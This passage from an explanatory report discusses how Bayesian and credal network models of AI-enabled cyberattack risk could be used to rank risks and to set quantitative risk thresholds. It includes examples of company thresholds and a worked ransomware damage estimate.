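The ranges, however, quickly become too wide to be useful. If an analyst treats the 5th and 95th percentiles in the ransomware baseline as firm limits, the probability that the whole attack succeeds lies between 0.1 and 43 percent. Monte Carlo simulation gives a much narrower range, because nine independent draws will almost never all be low or all be high. But some of this precision is false, because the simulation treats an expert's errors at different steps as unrelated. Large credal networks can also require a lot of computation.

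### Recommended uses and risk thresholds

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. They hope such models will eventually help companies choose defences, evaluators design better benchmarks, AI developers decide what to release and governments set limits on risk.

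Relative results are more reliable than totals because some errors in the baseline cancel out. But the narrow ranges that made AI appear to reduce the risk of espionage affected some scenarios more than others, so they can also distort a ranking. Before spending money based on a ranking, a company should check that the order stays the same under different reasonable estimates.

Jackson and colleagues want to use Bayesian networks for risk thresholds, which mark the point where a risk becomes intolerable. Most AI companies with cyber thresholds define them by what a model can do, and only a few include numbers. The AI company Magic, for example, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

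To replace a threshold written in words with a network, researchers would first have to divide it into measurable variables and supply a probability table for each. They would also need independent data, regular reviews of the network and tests of its validity. Even the Berkeley paper's own sample threshold, which refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", is difficult to convert in this way. Jackson and colleagues admit that it retains some of the vagueness they criticise in the companies' versions. They leave open whether each threshold should have its own network.

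The baseline must also stay fixed. Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for comparing new models with existing AI instead of with a world without AI. If four successive models each increased the risk by 20 percent over the one before, each increase might not look alarming on its own, but together they would double the risk.

A network can't determine how much risk is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues say this is a question for society, and a harder one because the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks have little influence over the companies that create the risk. Someone must also decide in advance what happens when a model crosses the risk threshold, such as pausing development or limiting who can use it.

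The rule would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty. Suppose a government set a limit of 500 million dollars a year for damage from ransomware against small companies. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely total in the simulation is 103 million dollars, which is below the limit. But if the rule allowed no more than a 5 percent chance that the expected damage was above 500 million, the same AI would fail, because the simulation's 95th percentile is 1.75 billion. The ranges for the number of groups and attempts are so wide that the risk might break that rule even without AI. A threshold meant to control AI would therefore have to limit the increase over the baseline, and the government would need an estimate of how uncertain that increase is.
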